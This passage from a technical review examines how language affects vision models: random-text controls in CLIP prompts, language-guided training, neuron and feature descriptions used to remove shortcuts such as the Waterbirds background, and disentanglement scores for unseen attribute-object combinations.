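The gain from VisFIS disappeared when the regions were random. VisFIS also raised accuracy on ordinary test data in all three datasets, for example from 71.4% to 72.8% on CLEVR-XAI. Shrestha and colleagues would expect this improvement from a model that had learned to use the image, and HINT and SCR had not achieved it.

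But the 10.5-point gap on CLEVR-XAI between relevant and random regions exaggerates the value of the annotations. Training with random regions makes the model unsure when the evidence it needs is present, which is worse than not training with regions at all. The gain over the best training method without annotations was 4.7 points, and it was smaller on the other two datasets, which use real photographs. CLEVR-XAI's scenes are computer-generated, so its annotations are exact.

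The tests may also hide the value of looking at the right region. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that a correct answer should require both visual grounding (relying on the relevant regions) and correct reasoning about those regions. If a test enforced this, models would give almost no correct answers without grounding. Reich and Schultz checked VQA-CPv2 using the same baseline model as Shrestha and colleagues. Of the questions with annotated regions, the model answered 14.2% correctly with grounding and 36.2% correctly without it. Grounding and accuracy on VQA-CPv2 can therefore each improve without the other.

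GQA-AUG is a stricter test for models that receive an image as a list of objects with their names, attributes and positions. If the answer to a question is "cat", the test changes the cat in the list to a dog or a bird and keeps the question the same, so a model that relies on the question alone will fail. Four models with ordinary training scored between 14% and 21%, and gave correct but ungrounded answers to at most 6% of the questions.

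Reich and Schultz then corrected the training inputs so that the object lists always included accurate information about the objects relevant to the question. The four models now scored between 59% and 64% on GQA-AUG, while their accuracy on the original questions rose by less than 2 points. This shows how much a test can underestimate the value of grounding. It does not support HINT or SCR, because the researchers improved the models' inputs rather than adding explanations. They also did not test random corrections.

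### Random words in CLIP's prompts

Scrambled controls have also changed how researchers interpret class descriptions. An earlier method asked GPT-3, a language model, to describe each class, and added the descriptions to CLIP's prompts, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". If $D_c$ is the set of prompts for class $c$, the class's score for image $x$ is the average similarity

$$\text{score}(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c}\langle v(x),u(d)\rangle$$

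where $v$ and $u$ are the image and text encoders. This improved accuracy and seemed to explain each decision, since a user could see which descriptions matched the image.

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, noticed that many of the descriptions were of little use for recognizing an image. Some foods had "a sour and spicy smell", and Peking duck, the dish, had "webbed feet". They replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"), using the same 30 or so for every class, and called the method WaffleCLIP. These are the results with a small CLIP model:

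| Text added to the class name | Mean accuracy on eight datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| GPT-3's descriptions, words shuffled | 57.55 |
| GPT-3's descriptions, swapped between classes | 55.03 |
| A broad category, such as "food" | 58.96 |
| A broad category and random text | 59.47 |

With two other CLIP models, GPT-3's descriptions were ahead of random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

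Random text helps because averaging reduces the effect of a prompt's wording. The vector for "a photo of a waffle" depends on the wording as well as the class. Each random addition changes the wording, so averaging the vectors keeps mainly what the prompts share, the class name. The additions have to go through the text encoder, since accuracy never rose above CLIP's when Roth and colleagues added random noise directly to the text vectors. Noise centred on the original vector averages out to roughly that vector, which still reflects the original wording.

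However, CLIP does respond to what the descriptions mean. True descriptions helped no more than noise, but swapping descriptions between classes lowered accuracy to 55.03%, which is worse than using no descriptions. The drop was largest for satellite images, where accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.6%.

The control also changes how to interpret gains under distribution shift. On ImageNet-R, CLIP scored 65.97%, GPT-3's descriptions lowered this to 65.12%, and random text raised it to 67.31%. Random text also did best on sketches and on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. It improved accuracy by 1.3 to 1.9 points on these three datasets and by 1.3 points on ordinary ImageNet, so most of the gain was a general improvement rather than effective robustness.

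### When the meaning of a prompt adds accuracy

Adding a broad category to the prompt can help when a class name is ambiguous. "Boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete, and including the word "breed" makes it clear that the dog is meant. Roth and colleagues had GPT-3 name what the classes in each dataset have in common and added this category to every prompt. Accuracy rose from 85.06% to 86.73% on pets and from 40.78% to 48.86% on satellite images.

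They then scrambled the categories between datasets. On pets, "place" in the prompt gave 79.91%, much worse than no category, so the meaning of "breed" mattered there. But on satellite images, "food" gave 47.81%, almost as much as the correct category, "land use". An irrelevant category therefore produced about 87% of the largest gain. On birds, "food" did slightly better than "bird".

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, separated the effects of meaning and averaging differently. They used the class name in only one prompt and left it out of the descriptions. Random text therefore can't help by rewording the class name, so any benefit has to come from the descriptions themselves. They also developed a way to select descriptions. The method uses CLIP to shortlist a few candidate classes for an image. For each candidate,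 it then uses labelled training images to find five descriptions that match that class's images better than the other candidates' images.

| Descriptions added to the class name | Birds (%) | Satellite images (%) | Textures (%) | Flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.69 | 40.92 | 43.09 | 62.81 |
| Written for the class by a language model | 51.79 | 43.31 | 43.09 | 62.97 |
| Assigned at random | 52.00 | 41.46 | 43.24 | 62.81 |
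| Selected with labelled images | 53.80 | 49.89 | 47.23 | 66.37 |
| Selected in the same way from a random pool | 52.31 | 40.82 | 44.73 | 66.12 |

Descriptions written for the class did little better than random ones, except on satellite images. This is partly because the table gives the best result over many weights for the class name. A large enough weight cancels out the effect of useless descriptions, so random ones could hardly worsen the result.

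The written descriptions do contain information about the classes. When Ma and colleagues classified images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes without using class names, descriptions from a language model gave 11.65% accuracy and random ones gave 0.08%. The language model's descriptions help little in ordinary use because CLIP already gets most of that information from the class name.

Ma and colleagues conclude that classification benefits from the meaning of descriptions if the right ones are selected. The last row of the table supports this for satellite images, where the gain disappeared with a random pool, but 93% of the gain remained for flowers. Most of the gain for flowers seems to have come from using the labelled images to pick out whichever text vectors happened to separate the classes. The method also selected some descriptions that were wrong for their class, such as "daisy-like flowers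 with white petals and yellow centers" for columbines.

### Scrambled descriptions in training

WaffleCLIP changes only the prompts of a trained model. Descriptions used during training can also change what the image encoder learns, as in the language guidance of Gowda and colleagues. Their appendix adds controls with scrambled descriptions, which the main experiments lacked.

For a batch of $N$ images, the extra loss in the explicit version is

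$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\lVert S_v-S_l\rVert^2$$

$S_v$ is the table of cosine similarities between the image vectors, and $S_l$ is the same table for the vectors of their class descriptions. Two images of dogs share a description, so their target similarity is 1. If the descriptions of "dog" and "bus" have a similarity of 0.3, the loss pushes the similarity between each dog image and each bus image towards 0.3. The descriptions affect training only through these target similarities.

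In the controls, Gowda and colleagues assigned descriptions to the wrong classes, used only the class names, or used a language model with random weights and so no knowledge of language. They tested on ordinary images (CIFAR-10), the face photographs in which hair colour is a shortcut for gender (Skewed-CelebA), and DN4IL. In DN4IL, a model learns the same classes in six styles, one after another, and is then tested on all six.

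| Descriptions | CIFAR-10 (%) | Skewed-CelebA (%) | DN4IL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84 | 61.28 | 24.15 |
| True, but language model has random weights | 91.09 | 67.25 | 22.27 |
| Shuffled | 93.05 | 68.85 | 24.78 |
| Class names only | 94.97 | 70.00 | 26.27 |
| True | 95.12 | 72.11 | 27.71 |

Gowda and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the content of the descriptions rather than from regularization, the extra loss's general tendency to prevent overfitting. True descriptions did best on every dataset, which supports this conclusion, but the size of the differences supports it only in part. On DN4IL, about 18% of the gain remained when the descriptions were shuffled, so content probably caused most of it. On CIFAR-10, shuffled descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so content clearly had an effect, but true descriptions raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

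On Skewed-CelebA, about 70% of the gain remained after shuffling, and 55% remained with random weights in the language model. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on what the descriptions meant, even though these face photographs had given the strongest evidence that language guidance protects against shortcuts. On another shortcut test, in which each CIFAR-10 class had its own colour tint in training, explicit guidance raised accuracy only from 16.5% to 18.2%.

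The number of classes may explain why the datasets differ. Skewed-CelebA has only two classes, so the target is 1 for two images of the same class and the similarity of the two descriptions for all other pairs. Swapping the descriptions would leave this target unchanged. The 3.3-point difference between true and shuffled descriptions must then come from chance variation over three training runs, or from a form of shuffling that did more than swap them. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so wrong descriptions can change the target, for example by giving a cat a higher similarity to a truck than to a dog.

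Random weights are also an imperfect control, because an untrained language model may give all descriptions similar vectors, which would push images of different classes together. That could explain why this version did worse than no guidance on CIFAR-10 and DN4IL. A cleaner control would use no language and set the target to 1 for images of the same class and to one fixed number for images of different classes.

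The implicit version has no extra loss. Besides the frozen language model, it adds two trainable layers, which convert the image features to the size the language model expects and back again. Gowda and colleagues removed parts of this arrangement and tested each version on Skewed-CelebA:

| Layers added before the classifier | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.28 | 1.21 |
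| The two trainable layers only | 62.25 | 2.81 |
| With a language model that has random weights | 57.41 | 8.10 |
| With a language model whose weights are shuffled | 70.94 | 0.12 |
| With the intact language model | 75.90 | 1.79 |

Shuffling rearranges the weights within each part of the language model. This keeps the same set of numbers but should destroy the model's knowledge of language. About two-thirds of the gain survived, so much of the benefit seems to come from the sizes of the weights. The remaining 5 points may come from language, as Gowda and colleagues suggest, though they don't explain how language would help.

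They also suggest that the language model works as an attention filter, directing the classifier to the meaningful parts of an image. The language model's attention mechanism can't do this directly, because it weighs the items in a sequence against each other and the method gives it each image as a single item.

AdamW, the algorithm used to train the implicit version, does not explain that version's gain, because without guidance it lowered accuracy on Skewed-CelebA from 61.3% to 58.0%. Explicit guidance also helped less with AdamW, adding 5 points rather than about 11, so the benefit of true descriptions depends on how the model is trained as well as on their meaning.

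## Describing a vision model's features in words to find and remove shortcuts

Language can also help people repair a vision model after training. They describe in words what the parts of the model respond to, remove any part whose description names a shortcut, and measure accuracy again. The words only guide the choice, so a fair test compares them with other ways of choosing what to remove.

A shortcut works for most images, so average accuracy can hide it. Most of these studies therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group of images the model classifies least accurately. The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. It has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land.

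### Descriptions of single neurons

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built MILAN, a system that writes a short description of each neuron in a vision model. For each neuron, it finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where the activation is strongest. A captioning network then proposes 50 descriptions of what the regions have in common, and MILAN picks the description $d$ with the highest score:

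$$\text{score}(d)=\log p(d\mid E)-0.2\,\log p(d)$$

$E$ is the set of marked regions, $p(d\mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron. The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has a probability of 0.08 for these regions and 0.0001 in general. The scores are then −1.70 for "objects" and −0.68 for "grass near animals", so MILAN picks the more specific phrase even though it is slightly less likely for these regions.

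To estimate the probabilities, Hernandez and colleagues collected about 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons from seven networks. The annotators often disagreed. Descriptions of the same neuron had an average similarity of 0.17 to 0.27, on a scale where identical texts score 1. MILAN also made mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as "noodle dishes".

To test whether they could remove a shortcut, the researchers first gave a classifier one. They trained it on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. Each test image had a random class name in the corner, usually a wrong one. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text.

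Of the 1,024 neurons examined, 300 had MILAN descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". Hernandez and colleagues deleted these neurons one after another, starting with those that mattered least on images without misleading text. Deleting 13 raised accuracy by 4.9 points, recovering 44% of the loss. When they ignored the descriptions and deleted neurons in order of importance alone, accuracy rose by less than 1 point, so the descriptions helped them choose which neurons to delete.

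But they used images with misleading text to decide when to stop deleting. Without those images, the gain was 3.1 points. They had also planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew which words to search for.

### Descriptions of the parts of CLIP's image vector

CLIP's image and text vectors share one space, so researchers can compare parts of its image encoder with text directly. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer. Its layers contain attention heads, small units that each gather information from across the image. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so the final image vector is a sum:

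$$v(I)=\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}(I)+r(I)$$

Here $c_{l,h}(I)$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$ for image $I$, and $r(I)$ is the contribution of everything else. Most of the direct effect on the vector came from the last four attention layers, which together have 64 heads in the most closely studied version.

Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it computes the similarity between every description and the head's contributions to many images, then picks the description whose similarity varies most. If "a photo taken in a forest" gets 0.9 for some images and 0.1 for others, while "a red object" gets 0.5 for all of them, the head is distinguishing forests rather than red objects. TextSpan then removes the chosen direction from the contributions and the remaining descriptions, and repeats the search, so each new description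 captures variation that the earlier ones missed.

Some heads specialized. One head's descriptions were of shapes, such as "an isosceles triangle", and another's were of places, such as Arizona and Alberta. When Gandelsman and colleagues reduced each head's output to what 60 descriptions could express, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%.

To remove the background shortcut on Waterbirds without any training, they read each head's description, marked the heads that seemed to encode location, and replaced each marked head's contribution with its average. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads, five times, and reported the best of the five results.

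| CLIP's image encoder | Worst group, unchanged (%) | Worst group, random heads removed (%) | Worst group, location heads removed (%) | All images, unchanged (%) | All images, location heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B) | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| Medium (ViT-L) | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 84.2 |
| Large (ViT-H) | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 77.0 | 84.1 |

Removing random heads gave 56% of the gain for the small encoder and 40% for the medium one. These figures are from the best of five random attempts, so they overstate the effect of a typical random removal. The rest of the gain is good evidence that the descriptions found heads that encode the background.

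The repair worked least well for the large encoder. Its accuracy rose to only 43.3% on waterbirds on land and fell from 69.8% to 62.3% on waterbirds on water. Most of its overall improvement came from landbirds on water.

Later work has automated the choice of heads and extended it to other models. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) scored each model's components and selected the ten most associated with location but not with the bird classes. Replacing these components with their averages raised worst-group accuracy in every model tested.

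### Words decoded from a classifier's features

An ordinary image classifier has no text encoder, so its features must be converted into a form that a language model can use. *TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network to convert a frozen classifier's features into input for a frozen language model. The network learned from 14 million captioned images to make the language model reproduce each caption. To explain an image, TExplain generates 1,000 sentences from the image's features and finds the most frequent words.

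For waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, "water" was more prominent than "bird". Taghanaki and colleagues then selected the training images whose most frequent word was not "bird", a little over a quarter of the total. In each image, they masked the region that matched its most frequent word, rather than removing parts of the model, and trained the classifier further on the masked images.

TExplain raised accuracy on the group its paper lists as worst from 89.8% to 95.6%, averaged over three runs. MaskTune, an earlier method that masks regions in all the training images without using descriptions, reached 95.2%, and random masking reached 91.7%. The standard deviations were between 2.5 and 8.1 points, so TExplain's 0.4-point advantage over MaskTune could easily be chance. On another group, which had lower average accuracy with every method, TExplain raised accuracy from 89.5% to 94.1%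 and MaskTune to 93.6%.

It is also unclear whether TExplain's words describe what the classifier uses. The translator was trained to write captions, so its output will include "water" if the features contain information about water, even if the classifier's final layer does not use it. In one check, people judged whether the words matched the image. In another, Taghanaki and colleagues applied TExplain to an image generator and compared the words with captions of the generated images. An image captioner could pass both checks without access to the features.

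### Keywords from a classifier's mistakes

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, don't look inside the classifier. Their method, Bias-to-Text, captions the validation images that the classifier gets wrong and extracts common keywords from the captions. It then uses CLIP to check whether each keyword $a$ fits the mistakes better than the correct answers:

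$$s(a)=\text{sim}(a,\text{wrong})-\text{sim}(a,\text{correct})$$

Each term is the average similarity between the keyword and the images in that set. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61, while "bird" scored −0.09 because every image shows a bird.

The method can find shortcuts that nobody planted. It found the keyword "flower" for ants that CLIP had classified as bees, and "cave" for wardrobes that another classifier failed to recognize in homes in low-income countries. But it needs the classifier to make mistakes, so if every waterbird in the validation set were on water, there might be few mistakes and "forest" would not appear as a keyword.

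To remove shortcuts, Kim and colleagues used CLIP and the keywords to assign each training image to a group, such as waterbirds in a forest. They then trained a classifier with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. They also tested this method on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair.

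| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, average (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) | CelebA, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| CNC, which infers groups without words | 88.5 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| DRO with groups from keywords | 90.7 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| DRO with true group labels | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |

The keywords worked as well as true group labels, which people would otherwise have to supply. But most of the gain over ordinary training did not require words, since CNC, which uses none, came within about 2 points on the worst groups.

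Kim and colleagues also added keywords to CLIP's prompts, which tests the keywords' meaning more directly. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 50.3% with ordinary prompts, 61.7% with keywords that had positive scores, such as "ocean", and 45.4% with keywords that had negative scores, such as "bird". The meaning of the added words therefore mattered here, unlike in many of the prompts that Roth and colleagues tested.

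### Smaller units from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron is often a poor target for repair because it can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in Hernandez and colleagues' examples responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, so deleting it would affect both. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

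$$x\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j$$

Each $n_j$ is a fixed direction called a feature, $f_j(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the $f_j(x)$ are zero for any one input. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) expanded CLIP's 768 activations per layer into 49,152 features.

They chose which features to remove without needing descriptions. They split the training images into those with and without the shortcut, then selected the features that were more active on average when it was present. Setting these features to zero raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1% on CelebA, where the task was to identify gender and the shortcut was blond hair. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%.

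These are the best results across twelve layers. When Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4%, the figures reached 86.7% and 36.6%. Removing ordinary neurons in the same way had almost no effect, which supports the idea that smaller units make better targets.

Sparse autoencoders helped more against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object. Removing 495 features raised CLIP's accuracy on three sets of attacked images (from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%) and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. An earlier defence that adds a learned prefix to the class name in CLIP's prompts achieved similar accuracy on the attacked images (73%, 66% and 83%) without changing the image encoder.

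*Dyslexify* (2025) instead removes whole attention heads that carry information about written text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) combines the two approaches by splitting attention heads' outputs into sparse features. It finds the relevant features without labelled examples.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced an ordinary vision transformer's "freight car" predictions partly to a graffiti feature. Removing such features made the model less dependent on shortcuts, but the seven classes the paper examined were already known to have shortcuts.

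Researchers can also use these features to prevent damage during further training. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, found that only 19% of the features active in the original CLIP remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Their method penalizes the model for activating previously inactive features, and it matched or exceeded the best existing methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions. However, they note that penalizing any change to the image vectors is alone enough to recover most of the robustness. That penalty requires neither meaningful features nor descriptions of them.

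### How well the descriptions fit

MILAN bases its description of a neuron on only the 15 images that activate it most strongly. If those images show lakes, MILAN may label the neuron "water" even if it also responds, less strongly, to blue sky. Deleting the neuron would then remove information about sky too. MILAN can also miss part of what the 15 images show. Its description of the neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

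One way to test a neuron's description is to use it to predict the neuron's activations. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) did this for 800 neurons of each of three types, choosing neurons with high-confidence descriptions. Average scores were between 0.148 and 0.194, out of a perfect 1. The test used only images from each neuron's top 20, so the low scores mean that the descriptions did little to predict which of the strong activations were stronger. Descriptions based on random images scored lower, between 0.104 and 0.154.

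Easy tests can make descriptions look better than they are. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) generates a description from up to five of a feature's strongest examples, then checks whether it separates other positive examples from random ones. If a feature responds only to birds over water, the description "birds" could pass this check, because few random images show birds. The test would need to include pictures of birds on land to catch the error.

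Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the measures for scoring neuron descriptions by making massive changes to the concept labels used to judge the descriptions. Scores on many common measures did not change, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a description is right.

An accurate description may still refer to something the model doesn't use. In experiments with toy models, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder's feature can have the right direction for a concept but never become active when the concept is present, so removing the feature would do nothing. The repair experiments are therefore more informative than agreement between descriptions and images.

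Descriptions also depend on the system that writes them. Taghanaki and colleagues warn that the language model's own biases could affect TExplain's output. For example, a language model that has learned that trains usually appear with tracks may mention tracks whether or not the features contain them. Kim and colleagues compared five captioning models and found that all produced the main keywords, such as "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one produced "rainforest" or "lake". They expect captioners trained on web images to do worse on medical and satellite images, where an unknown shortcut could do more harm.

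People can also misread a correct word. Hernandez and colleagues pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, and the classifier's prediction changed to "amphibian". ImageNet's "amphibian" class consists of amphibious vehicles, so the prediction was reasonable, but they took it as a confusion between vehicles and animals.

Some newer systems address the reliance on strong activations. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a system called MAIA can test its description of a neuron by editing images or generating new ones, and another method describes a neuron as a weighted mixture, such as three parts "dog" and two parts "cat".

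### Whether the repair needs the description

If researchers already have labels showing which images contain the shortcut, they can often repair the model without describing its features. Joseph and colleagues used such labels to choose which features to remove, and used group accuracies to decide how many. With the same labels, they could have trained a classifier with DRO, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 27 points in Kim and colleagues' comparison. The models differ, so the gains are not directly comparable, but DRO can be used without knowing what any feature means. Removing features does have the advantage of leaving the model's weights unchanged.

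Descriptions are more useful when nobody has labelled the groups. For example, the methods that found location heads in CLIP and keywords in Bias-to-Text didn't need a background label for each training image. But some repairs need neither group labels nor descriptions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) rescales a model's features so that all directions have equal variance before training a linear classifier on them. This helped on Waterbirds and CelebA, though less on a language dataset.

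Waterbirds may also be too easy a test for some current models. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tried to measure how well removing features reduced reliance on the background, but dropped the measure because DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer didn't seem to have learned that shortcut.

UrbanCars is harder because it has two shortcuts at once, the background and an object that often appears beside the car. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that use a language model to name the shortcuts and then adjust the image vectors to remove them. These methods did worse than a linear classifier with no repair. Giving them the correct text prompts did not close the gap, so even with the shortcuts named correctly, the methods could not remove them cleanly from the image vectors.

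## Measuring whether language separates the factors in visual representations

A model can classify images accurately even if its vectors mix colour and shape, so accuracy alone can't show whether language separates them. Researchers therefore also score the representation itself, using several measures that can give conflicting results even for four simple images.

### Three ways to encode four images

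Suppose the images show a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. An encoder could turn them into vectors in any of these ways:

| Image | Separate code | Rotated code | Tetrahedral code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Red square | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) |

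The separate code stores colour in its first coordinate and shape in its second. The rotated code is the separate code turned by 45 degrees, so each coordinate depends on both factors. The tetrahedral code adds a third coordinate to the separate code, equal to 1 for the red circle and the blue square and −1 for the other two images. The four images then lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, all equally far apart, as if each combination of colour and shape were a concept of its own.

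A common set of scores is DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, researchers train a simple predictor for each factor, often a linear one, and record how much the predictor relies on each coordinate. If $R_{ij}$ is the importance of coordinate $i$ for factor $j$, and there are $K$ factors, the disentanglement of coordinate $i$ is

$$D_i = 1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k}R_{ik}}$$

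A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. If colour and shape are the only factors, a coordinate with 90% of its importance for colour and 10% for shape scores 0.53. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's importance across coordinates, and is 1 if a single coordinate captures the whole factor. Informativeness is measured by the predictors' error.

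The separate code scores 1 for both disentanglement and completeness. In the rotated code, colour depends on the difference between the two coordinates and shape on their sum. Each coordinate therefore matters equally for both factors, and both scores are 0. The predictors make no errors with either code.

Linear factorization has its own score. Uselis and colleagues shift the embeddings so that their mean is zero, then use the average embedding of all red images as the vector for "red", and so on for every other concept value. If $f(x_c)$ is the embedding of an image with the combination $c$, and $u_{i,c_i}$ is the vector for its value of concept $i$, the score is

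$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_{c}\lVert f(x_c)-\sum_i u_{i,c_i}\rVert^2}{\sum_{c}\lVert f(x_c)\rVert^2}$$

In the rotated code, "red" is (0.71, −0.71) and "circle" is (0.71, 0.71). Their sum, (1.41, 0), is exactly the code for the red circle, so $R^2$ is 1 even though DCI gave this code zeros. In the tetrahedral code, "red" is (1, 0, 0) and "circle" is (0, 1, 0), so their sum leaves out the third coordinate. That coordinate accounts for a third of the total squared length, so $R^2$ is 0.67. DCI does not penalize the third coordinate, because a linear predictor of colour uses only the first coordinate and a linear predictor of shape uses only the second.

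Unlike DCI, $R^2$ doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and it falls when part of the vector is specific to a combination rather than determined by its parts separately. The tetrahedral code scores 0.67 even though it treats the four combinations as unrelated, so an $R^2$ needs to be compared with a baseline. With ten colours and ten shapes, a code that put all 100 combinations equally far apart would score only 0.18.

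### Unseen combinations in CLIP

To test whether more disentangled CLIP models are better at compositional generalization, researchers need combinations of attributes and objects that the models have not seen. Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024) built a dataset for this, ImageNet-AO (for "attribute-object"), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*. They paired 1,000 ImageNet class names with 140 adjectives, such as "wicker" and "moss covered", and used an image generator to draw all 140,000 combinations.

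People then removed images that did not clearly show both the object and the attribute. The researchers next dropped every combination whose two words appeared together in any caption of four public training collections, even if the words were not adjacent. Finally, they removed images that closely matched any in those collections. About 60,000 images of more than 20,000 combinations remained. The researchers could not search the private dataset behind OpenAI's CLIP models, so some combinations may not be new to those models.

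Each CLIP model had to choose the right attribute-object pair from about 21,000 options. Accuracy ranged from 12% for a small model trained on YFCC to 71% for a large one trained on two billion LAION images. The quality of the data mattered as well as the amount. Of two models with the same image encoder, the one trained on all of the CommonPool collection reached 54.7%, while the one trained only on its well-matched images and captions reached 63.6%.

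Abbasi and colleagues treated the object and the attribute as two factors and computed DCI and two other scores for the text and image embeddings. To compute one of the other two, the Z-diff score, they took pairs of images that share one factor, averaged the absolute differences between their vectors, and trained a classifier to tell which factor was shared. The classifier can do this for the separate code, where images of the same colour have the same first coordinate. In the rotated code, the absolute difference between a red circle and a red square is (1.41, 1.41), the same as between a red circle and a blue circle, so the classifier can't tell which factor was shared.

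Models with higher accuracy on unseen combinations tended to have more disentangled embeddings, and text embeddings were more disentangled than image embeddings. The same pattern appeared on Sprites and Shapes3D, two sets of artificial images with known factors.

Abbasi and colleagues ran two further tests on single coordinates, using Shapes3D. In the first, they found the 100 most important coordinates for each factor and counted how many the factors shared. In the second, they took two images that differed only in the colour of an object and swapped the most important colour coordinates between the images' vectors until CLIP matched each image to a caption with the other colour.

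| Image encoder | Training data | Coordinates in common | Coordinates swapped to change the colour | Accuracy on unseen combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION | 2 | 40 | 64.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 3 | 5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION | 5 | 60 | 61.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 4 | 10 | 49.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION | 7 | 90 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 6 | 30 | 47.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Conceptual Captions | 15 | 200 | 26.6 |
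| ResNet-50 | YFCC | 21 | 250 | 12.2 |

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that more accurate models have fewer coordinates in common and need fewer swaps. This holds among models trained on LAION data and among those trained on OpenAI data, and the two weakest models do worst on every measure. But OpenAI's models need far fewer swaps than LAION models with the same encoder, despite being 12 to 14 points less accurate. A more compact code for colour therefore doesn't explain why the LAION models are better at new combinations.

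The overall correlation may also have a simpler cause. Larger models and better data could improve accuracy and all three scores together, even if separation has no effect on accuracy. A model that recognizes attributes well will name more combinations correctly, and predictors trained on its embeddings will make fewer errors. One of the scores, explicitness, measures only how well a classifier can predict each factor from the whole embedding, so the rotated code would get a perfect score.

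A test that doesn't depend on axes gave a similar result. Abbasi and colleagues added the text vector for a new adjective to an image's vector and looked up the closest image, which should show the same object with the new attribute. The models trained on LAION and on another large collection, DataComp, did best at this and also had the highest accuracy on unseen combinations. This test comes closer to measuring linear factorization, although it used only 200 images per model.

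### Does separated text produce separated images?

Abbasi and colleagues also propose how language could cause the separation. Words are discrete, which should make it easy for a text encoder to keep objects and attributes apart. Contrastive training then maximizes the mutual information between text and image embeddings (how much one reveals about the other). They argue that this transfers the separation to the image embeddings.

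Let $y$ be the text embedding, with independent parts for object and attribute, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two parts of the image embedding. Mutual information splits into two terms:

$$I(x_1,x_2;y)=I(x_2;y)+I(x_1;y\mid x_2)$$

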